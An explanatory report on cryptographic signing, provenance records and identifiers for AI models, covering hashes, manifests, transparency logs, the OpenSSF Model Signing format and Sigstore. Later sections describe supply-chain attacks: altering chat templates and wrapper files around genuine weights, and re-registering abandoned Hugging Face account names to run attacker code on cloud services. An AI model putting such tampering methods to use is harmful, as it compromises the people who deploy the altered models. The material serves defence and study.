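# Model signing and provenance records: how AI models are identified and traced, and what standards and laws require

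## What does it take to know where an AI model came from?

Model signing means attaching a cryptographic signature to the files of an AI model, so that anyone who receives the files can check who released them and whether anyone has altered them since. A provenance record describes how the producer made the model and from what data, code and existing models. Both techniques come from ordinary software publishing. They matter for AI because models change hands often. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, says that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that puts it to use. The files may pass through several companies and volunteers in between, and each may change them.

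### From the producer to the user

A producer can publish a model's files, sell access to the model as an online service, or do both. When Alibaba's Qwen team released the files of Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, it also announced a hosted version that would accept longer inputs by default and include built-in tools. Customers of a hosted version never receive its files, so they cannot check them.

Weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model computes, make up most of a released model's size. On Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models, the Qwen3.6-27B release contains fifteen files of weights, a configuration file with the network's dimensions, tokenizer data for splitting text into the units the model processes, a chat template for formatting conversations as the model expects, a licence and a description. Any file in a released model is called a model artifact.

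Editing a model's configuration file can change how the model behaves, even though the file is tiny. In the repository for Qwen3-8B, an older model, it takes up 728 bytes out of 16.4 gigabytes. Qwen tells users of Qwen3.8-27B to change a few lines of the configuration if they need very long inputs, and warns that the edit may worsen results on shorter ones. A check that covered only the weights would miss such an edit.

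A model can pass through several parties before a user downloads it. For example, Qwen published a model called Qwen3 8B Base. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on reasoning text from its own larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, and published the result. A Hugging Face user known as bartowski then quantized DeepSeek's version, storing the weights with fewer bits to reduce memory use. LM Studio, whose software runs models on personal computers, offers the quantized files on a page titled *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B GGUF*, in sizes from three to eight bits per weight. The page showed 78,122 downloads in one month.

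The standard names for the parties come from *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Anthropic. Producers create models, distributors store and pass them on, and consumers use them. One company can hold several of these roles. DeepSeek was a consumer of Qwen's model and the producer of its own. Bartowski was also both a consumer and a producer, while Hugging Face and LM Studio distributed the files.

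The person at the end of this chain has LM Studio's description, which names the original model, its creator, the person who quantized it and the exact release of the conversion tool. It does not give the revision of DeepSeek's files that was converted, which matters because producers keep editing their repositories after release. Qwen3-8B's, for example, had accumulated 18 recorded changes. LM Studio also declines to guarantee that the models it lists are accurate or complete. The description may well be right, but it is ordinary text that a reader has to take on trust.

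### Hashes, signatures and logs

Cryptography replaces some of that trust with checks that a computer can run. The basic tool is the hash, a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a value beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. The hash of a 16-gigabyte model is the same length, and changing any byte of the model changes the hash. The US federal standard, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), requires that it be infeasible to construct a file that matches a given hash or to find two different files with the same hash.

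A fictional company, Alder, releases a small model. Alder computes the hash of every file and records the hashes in a list called a manifest.

| File in Alder's model, version 1.2 | Hash (invented and shortened) |
|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 9c41… |
| config.json | 07be… |
| chat_template.jinja | e2d8… |

A manifest alone protects against accidents but does little against an attacker, who can change a file and then update the list to match. So Alder signs the manifest. It has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares with everyone. Alder uses the private key to compute a digital signature over the manifest, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the manifest. A hospital that downloads the model checks the signature first, then recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the list. If an attacker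 has altered even one character of the chat template, the third hash will no longer match, and if they have also updated the list to hide the change, the signature check will fail.

The attacker's only remaining option is to generate a new pair of keys, sign the altered manifest and present it as Alder's. The signature would be mathematically valid. NIST points out that anyone with a key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The hospital therefore needs assurance that the public key belongs to Alder. This usually comes from a certificate, a document that states who owns the key and is signed by a trusted third party called a certification authority.

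The Coalition for Secure AI advises against signing each file separately, because users would have to fetch and check many signatures, and files from different versions could get mixed in the same folder. A single signature over the whole manifest avoids both problems. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format that uses this approach.

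Alder's signed manifest is the simplest case of a signed statement, which is a claim about an artifact, signed by the party that makes it. Specifications usually call this an attestation. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues acknowledge in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a proposed internet standard, that the word is used in different senses. One established definition concerns measurements that a computer's hardware stores and signs, a different thing that this report calls hardware attestation. Another concerns a declaration that something meets stated requirements.

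A thief who steals Alder's private key can sign a malicious "version 1.3" that passes every check described so far. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* works through this situation for an imaginary phone maker, and the same remedy works for models. Alder enters each release in a transparency log, a public record where people can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The hospital's software rejects any model that has no entry, so the thief must log a fake to get it accepted, and Alder's staff can see the entry. When they find the hash of a model they never released, they conclude that someone else has the key and replace the key.

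Google TrustFabric stresses, however, that a log nobody monitors would leave the phone maker no better off, since the thief could log a fake entry as easily as the company logs a real one. Birkholz and colleagues note that dishonest signers can still sign false statements, though a log keeps them from hiding those statements later. In their design, the log's operator returns a signed receipt for each entry, which a consumer can check offline.

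### Four questions and three kinds of claim

"Where did this model come from?" bundles together several questions, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for the next.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Who published this model? | A signature, plus a reliable link between the key and a person or organization |
| Are these the published bytes? | Hashes that match a signed manifest |
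| How did the producer make it? | A provenance record of the process and its inputs |
| Which earlier models does it descend from? | The lineage: the models among those inputs, and their own inputs in turn |

The copy of Qwen3.6-27B mentioned above shows that the first two questions are separate. Someone other than Qwen duplicated it from Qwen's repository on Hugging Face, but its files may be identical to Qwen's byte for byte, which a comparison of hashes would settle. Quantization rewrote the weights in LM Studio's compressed model, so its bytes match nothing that Qwen or DeepSeek released, but its lineage is easy to state. DeepSeek's signature on its own fine-tuned model would answer the first two questions but would not establish Qwen's part in it.

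The Coalition for Secure AI sorts signed claims about models into three kinds:

- An integrity claim has the form "identity A attests that model X has this hash".
- A provenance claim has the form "identity A attests that model X came from process P with inputs I".
- A property claim has the form "identity A attests that model X has property P", for instance a certain score on a benchmark.

Integrity claims address the second question, and provenance claims address the third and fourth. The first question has no category of its own because every claim includes an identity. Ordinary software supply chains already use integrity and provenance claims. The Coalition added property claims because a model's behaviour is hard to infer from its files or ingredients. Property claims do not show where a model came from, though they may be what a buyer most wants to know.

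The integrity claim is currently by far the easiest to make, because a program can compute hashes from the finished files without knowing their history. Google (2023) acknowledged that signatures "cannot answer every question" users have about a model, and proposed adding signed records of how producers built it.

### Deciding whom to believe

Although a hospital can recompute a hash, it cannot retrain Alder's model to check whether Alder described the training honestly. For claims like this, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends the "claimant model", in which no central authority certifies that statements are true. The consumer first decides whether to trust the identity behind a claim, then checks the signature. If both are in order, the consumer accepts the content as that party's assertion. If the claim turns out to be false, the consumer trusts that party less in future.

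In practice, an organization writes its decisions into a policy. It might accept models only from named producers, or reject any model whose provenance claim includes a dataset it distrusts. The policy can also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files, which can run hidden code when opened. Some users won't want to check signatures themselves. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes how model hubs could verify signatures and show the result, so that users could either repeat the check or rely on the hub.

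The approach comes from the *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Trillian, an open-source project for building transparency logs. It defines four roles. A claimant makes a claim, a believer acts on it, a verifier can find out whether it is true, and an arbiter can act if it is false. If Alder claims that its model contains no known backdoor, the hospital is the believer, an outside security laboratory might be the verifier, and a regulator or the press could be the arbiter. Every claim must be falsifiable, which rules out vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously", even if they are signed.

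Believers can then act on a claim at once and leave it to verifiers to catch falsehoods later, or they can wait for verification. Trillian suggests acting at once when the stakes are low and the claimant has a good reputation, and being more cautious as the possible loss grows. A hobbyist trying out a chatbot and a hospital choosing a diagnostic model could reasonably treat the same signature differently.

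A claim can be false without the claimant lying. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* lists software bugs, human error, greed, a disloyal employee, coercion by an outsider and theft of the signing key as causes of false claims. The claimant approach deals with all of these after the fact, by lowering trust in the claimant. This is a real penalty for a company with a reputation to protect, but a weak one for an anonymous uploader who can open a new account the same day.

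The Coalition for Secure AI also states that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true only for consumers who require a signature and know who should have signed the model. A distributor who strips the signature from an altered model will still fool anyone willing to run unsigned files.

### Authentic is not the same as safe

Even if the hospital has exactly the files that Alder meant to release, Alder may have trained the model badly or on data that an attacker had poisoned, and its signature will still verify. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training and the data. In the phone maker's case, Google TrustFabric likewise treats "has this hash" and "has no known attack vectors" as separate claims and assigns them to different verifiers. The company's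 own security team can confirm the first from its release records, but an outside firm has to analyse the software to confirm the second.

An insider could tamper with a model after training ends and before the company signs it for publication, and the tampered version would then carry a valid signature. The Coalition therefore wants producers to sign as early as possible and again on release. Birkholz and colleagues note that a signature can also continue to verify after people have found the signed information to be unreliable.

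The Coalition is less convincing when it tells producers that signing makes them immune to claims of negligence or liability. NIST describes nearly the opposite use, in which the recipient shows the signature to a third party as evidence that the signatory made it. Signing therefore makes it harder for a producer to disown a defective model.

### True is not the same as complete

In March 2026 the software company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing code. Cursor attributed the model's gains over its predecessor to continued pretraining, meaning further broad training of an existing model, followed by reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. It did not say that the existing model was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned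 Kimi from the start.

Moonshot confirmed, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used the model under an authorized commercial partnership. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) sets out the same training stages that Cursor had described, with Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. But omitting Kimi K2.5 changed the meaning of what Cursor did disclose. According to The Decoder, Sanger had told Bloomberg that the model's training used only code. That could be true, at most, of the training Cursor did itself, and the technical report describes even that data as "code-dominated".

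If Cursor had signed its launch announcement, the signature would have verified even though the announcement left out the model's connection to Kimi. A formal provenance claim of the form "process P with inputs I" has the same limit. It can describe every listed input accurately and still omit one, and the signature covers only what is listed. A transparency log preserves the statements people submit but cannot detect what they left out. In Cursor's case, people outside the company found the missing fact. VentureBeat credits a developer who intercepted Cursor's network traffic and found the Kimi model's identifier in it, while The Decoder credits Kimi employees who examined the model.

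## How is a model signed, and what does a valid signature prove?

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) gives all producers and consumers the same layout for a signed manifest. If Alder, the imaginary company with the three-file model, invented its own layout, the hospital would need Alder's software to read it. Sigstore publishes a free program that implements OMS, and the October 2025 release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), lets a producer sign a whole folder with one command.

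### From a folder of files to a signature

The program starts by hashing every file in the model's folder. It skips the bookkeeping files of Git, the version-control system many hosting sites use, and any other files the producer excludes. It can also cut large files into pieces called shards and hash them separately, so that several processors can share the work, but smaller shards make the list of hashes longer. In *change default shard size to 1GB*, spencerschrock (2025) raised the default from about one megabyte to one gigabyte, which made hashing 5% to 87% faster and shrank the manifest by 99.9%. With the new default, a 16.4-gigabyte model such as Qwen3-8B needs roughly 20 hashes instead of about 16,000.

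Separate hashes also let users check only the files they need. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a hub that offers the same weights in two file formats, and each user loads only one.

Next, the program arranges the file names and hashes as a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software. An in-toto statement has subjects, which are the artifacts it concerns, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. Sigstore's documents are inconsistent about where the list of files goes. The 1.1.1 release page puts it among the subjects, while the library's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, puts it in the predicate. A tutorial that walks through the code, hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, supports the second version. Sigstore's *Releases* list a change of format shortly before version 1.0, so the release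 page may describe an older layout. The difference matters to anyone writing a separate program to read OMS signatures, but not to people who use Sigstore's.

The program then computes a digital signature over the statement and puts both in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which keeps the manifest and its signature in one file. The Sigstore bundle wraps this envelope and adds what the hospital needs to check the signature. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), this is a public key or a certificate chain for ordinary signatures. For signatures made through Sigstore's own service, it is a certificate and the details of a log entry. The bundle has the same format in every case, so a producer can use OMS without Sigstore's service.

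Signing produces a small file, named model.sig by default, that sits beside the model. The Coalition prefers a separate file because building signatures into models would mean adapting a growing number of file formats. The model's files don't change, so software without OMS support can still load them.

Operating system publishers often sign a whole release as a single block. Red Hat argues that this works poorly for models, because after a small edit to a configuration file, the publisher has to sign and distribute many gigabytes again. Under OMS, Alder would still need a new signature after such an edit, but the hash of the weights would stay the same, and the hospital would need to download only the new configuration file and signature.

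To verify a model, the program checks the signature first and then the hashes, as the hospital did in the earlier example.

### Three ways to hold a key

OMS does not prescribe who vouches for the signer. The simplest choice is a bare key pair, where Alder creates the keys, gives the hospital the public one and guards the private one for as long as it is in use. The program also supports hardware devices that store private keys. A key on such a device is harder to copy than one in a file on a laptop.

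With an organizational certificate, the hospital trusts a certification authority, either a public one or one that a company runs for itself. Alder can then change its signing key without contacting every customer, because the authority certifies the new key. A producer can also sign its own certificate, but this adds little assurance over a bare key, and Red Hat warns that many organizations' security policies discourage it.

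Sigstore's service removes the need for a stored key. An Alder employee runs the signing command and logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft in a browser window. The login provider issues a token that confirms who they are. Sigstore's certification authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a public key to that identity. According to Sigstore, the certificate is valid only briefly, for long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signature and the certificate.

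The hospital can check the signature years later, after the certificate has expired, because the log entry's timestamp shows that Alder signed while the certificate was valid.

Sigstore accepts the identities of automated systems as well as people. On GitHub, such an identity names a particular script in a particular repository and branch, so the hospital could require a signature from Alder's release script and reject one from an employee's own account. When a person signs, their email address becomes part of a public record, so a shared address for releases is usually better.

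| | Bare long-lived key | Organizational certificate | Sigstore certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital must know | Alder's public key | Which authority to trust, and Alder's name | Alder's login identity and login provider |
| What a thief must obtain | The private key | The private key | Control of the login |
| How Alder responds | Tells every user to drop the key | Asks the authority to revoke the certificate | Recovers the login and warns users about the fake |
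| Public record of each signing | None by default | None by default | An entry in the log |

### When a key is stolen

A thief with a copy of a long-lived key can keep signing with it until users stop trusting the key. If the key has a certificate, the authority can revoke the certificate by announcing that it is no longer valid. Nobody can do that for a key without a certificate, so Alder would have to warn every user itself.

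Revoking a key can also cast doubt on legitimate signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) lists revoked and expired keys among the reasons software signatures fail. If Alder signed ten models with one key and revokes it after a theft, all ten signatures become suspect, along with the thief's. The hospital could keep the older models only if it had reliable evidence that Alder signed them before the theft, which an ordinary signature does not provide.

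Short-lived certificates largely avoid this problem, because a stolen key is useless once its certificate has expired. But someone who steals the login to Alder's release account can obtain a genuine certificate and sign a malicious model with it. Even after Alder recovers the account, the malicious model's signature will still verify and its entry will stay in the log, so the hospital has to block that model by its hash.

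Santesson and Housley's *One Signature Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, goes further in the same direction. A signer creates a key, uses it once and destroys it immediately, and the certificate never expires and is never revoked. This makes old signatures easier to check, but it also means that users need some other way to learn that a signed file is bad.

### How a log proves that it contains an entry

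A Sigstore signature comes with an inclusion proof, which shows that the signing event is in the log. The hospital can check the proof without downloading the log.

Suppose the log has eight entries, A to H, and Alder's is C. The log's software hashes each entry. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, giving four values that stand for AB, CD, EF and GH. Another round gives ABCD and EFGH, and a last round gives a single root value, which the log's operator signs. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

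To prove that C is there, the operator supplies three hashes: those of D, AB and EFGH. The hospital does the rest:

1. It hashes C and combines the result with D's hash to get CD.
2. It combines AB with CD to get ABCD.
3. It combines ABCD with EFGH to get the root, and compares this with the root that the operator signed.

If the two roots match, C was in the log when the operator signed. A forger would have to find a different entry that leads to the same root, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

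Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with eight entries needs three hashes because 2³ is 8, and one with a million entries needs 20 because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes long, so a 20-hash proof takes 640 bytes. Sigstore's program stores the proof in the bundle and checks it automatically.

The inclusion proof shows that a signature was recorded in the public log, but not that the signer was authorized. If a thief signs through Alder's stolen login, the proof will still be genuine, and only Alder can recognize the entry as fake. Sigstore therefore tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity, and it is developing a monitor that runs automatically on GitHub. Signatures made with a bare key or an ordinary certificate aren't logged by default, so if Alder uses either one, monitoring the log won't reveal a thief's signatures.

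### Three altered copies

Alder signs version 1.2 through Sigstore as release@alder.example, using a GitHub login. The hospital gives the verification program that address and login provider, checks the original files and sees "Verification succeeded". The hospital then receives three other copies.

| What arrives | Signature on the manifest | Files compared with the manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
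| One byte of the chat template has changed | Valid, from Alder | One hash differs | Fails |
| Someone has added a fourth file, helper.py | Valid, from Alder | Three match, one is not listed | Fails |
| An outsider has changed the template and signed the new set | Valid, but from the outsider | All match | Fails |

In a test much like the first case, Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed IBM model, and the program returned "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch". The wording is a little confusing because the mismatch is between the files and the list. Since version 1.1.0, the message has also included details about the cause of the failure.

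The added file makes the check fail because the program compares complete lists of files. In its *Signature verification* instructions, IBM asks users to make sure they have not added, removed or changed any files before they run the check. Extra files are often harmless, such as notes that hospital staff saved in the folder, and version 1.1.0 introduced an option to ignore them. But if the hospital's software runs any script it finds in the model's folder, ignoring helper.py gives an attacker a way to run code.

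In the third case every mathematical check passes, and the copy fails only because the hospital named the signer it expected. The login provider must match as well as the address. In hsiangjenli's tutorial, a signature made with a GitHub login failed verification when the user told the program to expect Google. Sigstore has no default for the expected identity, because the program has no way to determine whom a user should trust. The hospital should get Alder's signing identity from a source other than the download page, such as a contract or Alder's own website. If it copies the identity from the outsider's page, the altered model will pass.

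A signature check is also only as reliable as the program that performs it. Sigstore reports that version 1.0 had a bug that made it display a message that verification had passed and return the exit code for success after a failed check. Automated systems usually read only the exit code, so they could have accepted all three altered copies. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

After a successful check, the hospital knows that somebody with control of Alder's key or login signed this manifest, and that the files on its disk match the list. It does not know whether a newer version exists. An attacker could send it version 1.1, which has a known flaw, along with Alder's genuine old signature, and the check would succeed.

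### When to check

A signature check can detect only changes made before it runs. The OpenSSF recommends verifying a model when it reaches a hub, when an organization selects it for an application, and when a developer uses it as the input for another model. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends verifying it right after download and just before software loads it from disk.

Checks at upload mainly benefit the hub, which can reject models with invalid signatures or with files missing from the manifest. The Coalition still expects consumers to verify again. Checks at download catch changes made at the hub or in transit, but the files may then stay on a company's servers for months, where its own staff can access them. In 2024 an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sabotaged AI models inside the company. A signature check at download would not have revealed later changes of that kind.

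Some tools already check models at deployment. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced an add-on that validates models on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

Checking a model every time it loads is slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU). At that rate, a 16.4-gigabyte model would take about 50 seconds. The weights also have to pass through the CPU's memory, a step that some modern systems skip to save time by sending them from storage straight to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model.

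The Sentry system moves the hashing to the GPU. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of GPU threads hash the blocks at the same time. The GPU then combines the hashes in pairs, as in a transparency log, until one hash remains. Sentry compares that hash with the value that the producer signed.

A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to hash them. Copying all the layers into one continuous block was fast but doubled the memory needed, adding 8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL. Hashing each layer separately used little extra memory but was usually the slowest. The best method left the layers in place and used a small table to look up where each thread should read, which added only 54 megabytes for GPT2-XL.

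The method that left the layers in place was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. It was fastest relative to the CPU when hashing the largest model with SHA3, a hash function that CPUs compute slowly. Many CPUs have special instructions for the more common SHA-256. With that function, the method was at most about 30 times as fast as the CPU on the main test GPU and 52 times as fast on the A100, a data-centre GPU.

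These gains would probably be smaller against a well-tuned CPU program. Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with a simple version that hashes data in sequence, whereas the OMS program can hash shards in parallel. The largest model they tested was GPT2-XL, which is tiny by current standards. Sentry also runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs. Even so, their results make it plausible that a company could check a model's weights every time it loads them.

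To adopt Sentry, producers such as Alder would have to sign a second value, because Sentry hashes the weights as they are stored in memory and the result will not match the file hashes in an OMS manifest. Sentry's model check also covers only the weights, so the hospital would still need an ordinary check for the configuration file and the chat template.

### Files that the signature leaves out

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, University of Central Florida, August 2026) shows how an attacker can compromise a model package without changing the model's weights. The paper studies the text files and small programs that accompany a model. Some of these insert a user's question into a template or edit the answer before the user sees it, while others hold settings. In the scenario tested, a malicious developer takes a genuine model, alters these files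 and uploads the package again as if it were the official release.

They tried this on fifteen language and vision models, using harmless changes such as an added banner or disclaimer. In their main tests, which used five of the models, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs when there were no defences. When they simulated partial signing, where a signature covers the weights but not the surrounding files, the change still appeared in 75% to 82% of outputs. Even that reduction is hard to attribute to the signatures, since they did not cover the altered files.

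Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the full package closes the gap. They infer this from how signatures work and did not measure it, but the argument is sound. The altered files would no longer match the producer's manifest, and if the attacker signed the package again, it would carry the wrong identity.

OMS covers the whole folder unless the signer excludes files, so it avoids the worst form of this problem. Since version 1.1.0, the program has recorded those exclusions in the signature and applied them automatically during verification, so an attacker can change an excluded file without causing a failure. If Alder had excluded its chat template, the hospital would see "Verification succeeded" whatever the template contained. A careful consumer therefore reads the list of exclusions as well as the result.

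A model's signature also does not cover files outside the folder. Many applications keep their prompt templates and output-editing code in their own software, so the company that builds the application has to protect those files itself.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has the largest deployment that is clearly in regular use. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog with OMS since March 2025. Signed models have a badge on their pages, and users can download the signature and check it with the standard program. NVIDIA uses an organizational certificate and signs just before publication, so the signature does not show whether a model was changed between training and release.

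Users download NVIDIA's certificate from NGC, the same service that offers the models. This works well for checking a copy of a model obtained elsewhere. Users are less protected against an attacker who controls NGC and could replace the model, signature and certificate together, unless they saved the certificate earlier or confirm it some other way.

The signed models that NVIDIA displays include Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it proves that NVIDIA published this package but doesn't prove Meta's role in making the model.

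IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, using a company email address as the signing identity and its own login service as the identity provider. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break existing uses.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach, prototyped on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Authors uploaded models as usual, and the site signed them automatically with a Sigstore certificate tied to the author's Kaggle account. Access controls determined who could sign for an organization. The OpenSSF writes in one place that it "integrated" OMS into Kaggle but elsewhere calls the work an experiment, so it is safer to regard it as a trial.

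Automatic signing saves publishers almost all the effort but gives a weaker guarantee. Schorlemmer and colleagues point out that when a registry signs on a publisher's behalf, users cannot detect malicious changes the registry made before signing. If Alder signed its model on its own computers, users could detect such changes.

An OMS signature is a separate file, so a producer can upload it to Hugging Face with the rest of the model. In 2025, Red Hat was still hoping for integration with Hugging Face.

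When Schorlemmer and colleagues studied Hugging Face, the signing it supported covered individual commits (recorded changes to a repository) rather than the finished model. A repository can mix signed and unsigned commits, so one with some valid signatures may still contain files that nobody signed.

Only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face were usable, compared with 50.2% on PyPI, which distributes Python software; 68.5% on Maven, which distributes Java software; and 100% on Docker Hub, which distributes packaged applications called container images. The study came out in 2024, before OMS, so it cannot show how many producers sign whole models today.

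It is more useful as a guide to what makes people sign. Maven requires signatures, and nearly all of its packages had them. PyPI had played down signing, and its use there fell. Docker Hub was the only one of the four registries with dedicated signing tools, which probably explains its perfect score. Neither news of major attacks nor new standards recommending signing had a visible effect. Publishers who had signed one package tended to keep signing.

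These comparisons assume that publishers on the four sites behave alike. That is doubtful, since a researcher uploading an experimental model has different habits from a company maintaining a Java library. But the gap between Maven and the other three sites is large. If models follow the same pattern, a rule or a default setting on Hugging Face would increase signing more than another recommendation to producers.

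## What identifies a model and its version?

People usually refer to a model by a name such as Qwen3-8B, whereas an OMS signature covers a list of hashes. Whoever assigns a name, version number or repository path can later attach it to different files. A hash depends only on the files, so it always identifies the same content. ISO's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025) notes that anyone with a copy of the files can compute such an identifier without a registry or central authority.

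Names are easy to read and search for. A reader can tell from "Qwen3-8B" that the model belongs to Qwen's third generation and has about eight billion parameters. But two different sets of files can have the same name.

If the hospital knows the hash of Alder's weights, it can recognize them on any server and under any name. But it can't work out from the hash what the model is or where to get it, and ISO's standard doesn't cover how to find a copy. Hashes also don't show how similar two files are, since even a tiny edit produces an unrelated value.

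### One model under five schemes

DistilBERT is a small open language model. Its current name on Hugging Face is `distilbert/distilbert-base-uncased`, made up of an account name and a model name.

Hugging Face repositories use Git, which computes a hash for every commit. The hash covers all the files, the previous commit, and details such as the author and date, so uploading identical files to a new repository will produce a different commit hash. A new commit hash also doesn't mean the model has changed. For example, Protect AI's *distilbert / distilbert-base-uncased*, a page of security scans, lists one version with the message "Minor grammar fix" and another with "Adds tokenizer_config.json file".

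For very large files such as model weights, a Git repository holds a small pointer file with the SHA-256 hash of the weights, which are stored elsewhere. Commit hashes normally use SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have constructed different files with the same hash. The SHA-256 hashes in an OMS manifest are therefore stronger evidence than a commit hash.

A Package URL, or PURL, combines an assigned name with a version. Ecma International's *Package-URL (PURL) specification* (2025) sets out seven components:

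`scheme:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath`

A PURL requires only the scheme (always "pkg"), the type and the name, so a valid one can leave out the version. Separate documents define each type. Package-url's *PURL TYPES* uses the commit hash as the version of a Hugging Face model. For a model in MLflow, a system that companies use to manage their own models, it uses the MLflow version number. The stability of an MLflow model's PURL therefore depends on the company's numbering.

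package-url's example for DistilBERT has no account name, because the model used to be called just `distilbert-base-uncased`. A program that compares PURLs as text would treat the old one and the new one, which includes the account name, as two models, even if the commit is the same. The DistilBERT repository also offers weights in several formats, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. A user complained on GitHub that the Hugging Face PURL type has no way to tell such formats apart. The subpath in the general PURL standard could point to one file, but people would have to agree to use it that way.

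SWHID, the scheme that ISO standardized, consists only of hashes. According to the SWHID Working Group, it can identify single files, directories, commits, releases and snapshots of a whole repository. For a commit, it reuses Git's hash. A directory's identifier depends only on its contents, so it can match across two repositories with different histories. For a model, however, the identifier computed from downloaded files will differ from the one computed from the Git repository, because the repository contains a pointer in place of the weights.

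OmniBOR also identifies files by hash, and it links each file that a build tool produces to the hashes of its input files, so that people can trace a compiled program back to its source code. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) instead names products by vendor, product and version. NIST maintains a dictionary of these names, which security teams use to look up known vulnerabilities. CPE has no rule for turning a Hugging Face repository into a vendor, product and version, so it suits the software that loads DistilBERT better than DistilBERT itself.

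| Scheme | Assigned or computed | One version of DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Git commit hash | Computed | `043235d6088ecd3dd5fb5ca3592b6913fd516027` |
| Package URL | Assigned name, computed version | `pkg:huggingface/distilbert/distilbert-base-uncased@043235d6088ecd3dd5fb5ca3592b6913fd516027` |
| SWHID | Computed | `swh:1:rev:043235d6088ecd3dd5fb5ca3592b6913fd516027` |
| OmniBOR | Computed | A separate hash for each file |
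| CPE | Assigned | No standard way to write it |

The schemes are compatible with one another, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group suggests that an inventory list every identifier a model has.

### One name, different files

Hugging Face's software downloads the latest commit on a repository's main branch unless the user asks for a particular version. The *distilbert/distilbert-base-uncased* page lists 22 commits, including 12040ac, which has the message "Updates incorrect tokenizer configuration file".

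Suppose two laboratories run the same program, which requests DistilBERT by name, one the day before that correction and the other the day after. They receive the same weights but different tokenizer settings, so their results may differ even though their papers name the same model.

The software has to translate "main" into an exact commit at download time. According to a forum answer reposted on longform.social, the function that fetches a whole repository does this once and takes every file from that commit. A program that requests files one by one could get files from two versions if the producer changes the repository between requests.

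Pinning a model means requesting one exact commit. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, programmers do this by setting "revision" to the commit hash. A user in the forum thread *Permalink for repositories* found that a link to a file can be pinned by replacing "main" in the address with the commit hash. A program that pins a model receives the same files every time, or an error if they are no longer there.

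A readable label such as "v1.2" is less reliable than a hash, because its owner may be able to move it to a different version. The package-url rules for Docker prefer a SHA-256 identifier to a tag for this reason.

A pinned program also misses corrections. A laboratory that pinned DistilBERT just before commit 12040ac would still be using the incorrect tokenizer configuration. Someone has to follow the changes, test the newer version and update the pin.

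### Abandoned account names

Someone else can also take over the account name in a repository's path. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after a user or organization deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name. The new owner can then upload a model under the old model's name and receive requests meant for the original.

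If the original owner deletes the account, programs that request the model start to fail, which may alert their operators. The problem is harder to notice when the owner first transfers the model to another account, for instance after a company takeover. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so they keep working. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model without any interruption.

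Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy selected Hugging Face models. The researchers found several whose authors had deleted their accounts, though Google still marked the models as verified. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code to open a connection to their servers. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, the code ran and gave them access to the model's container, an isolated environment with limited permissions.

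The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers gained the permissions of the Azure endpoint running the model. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

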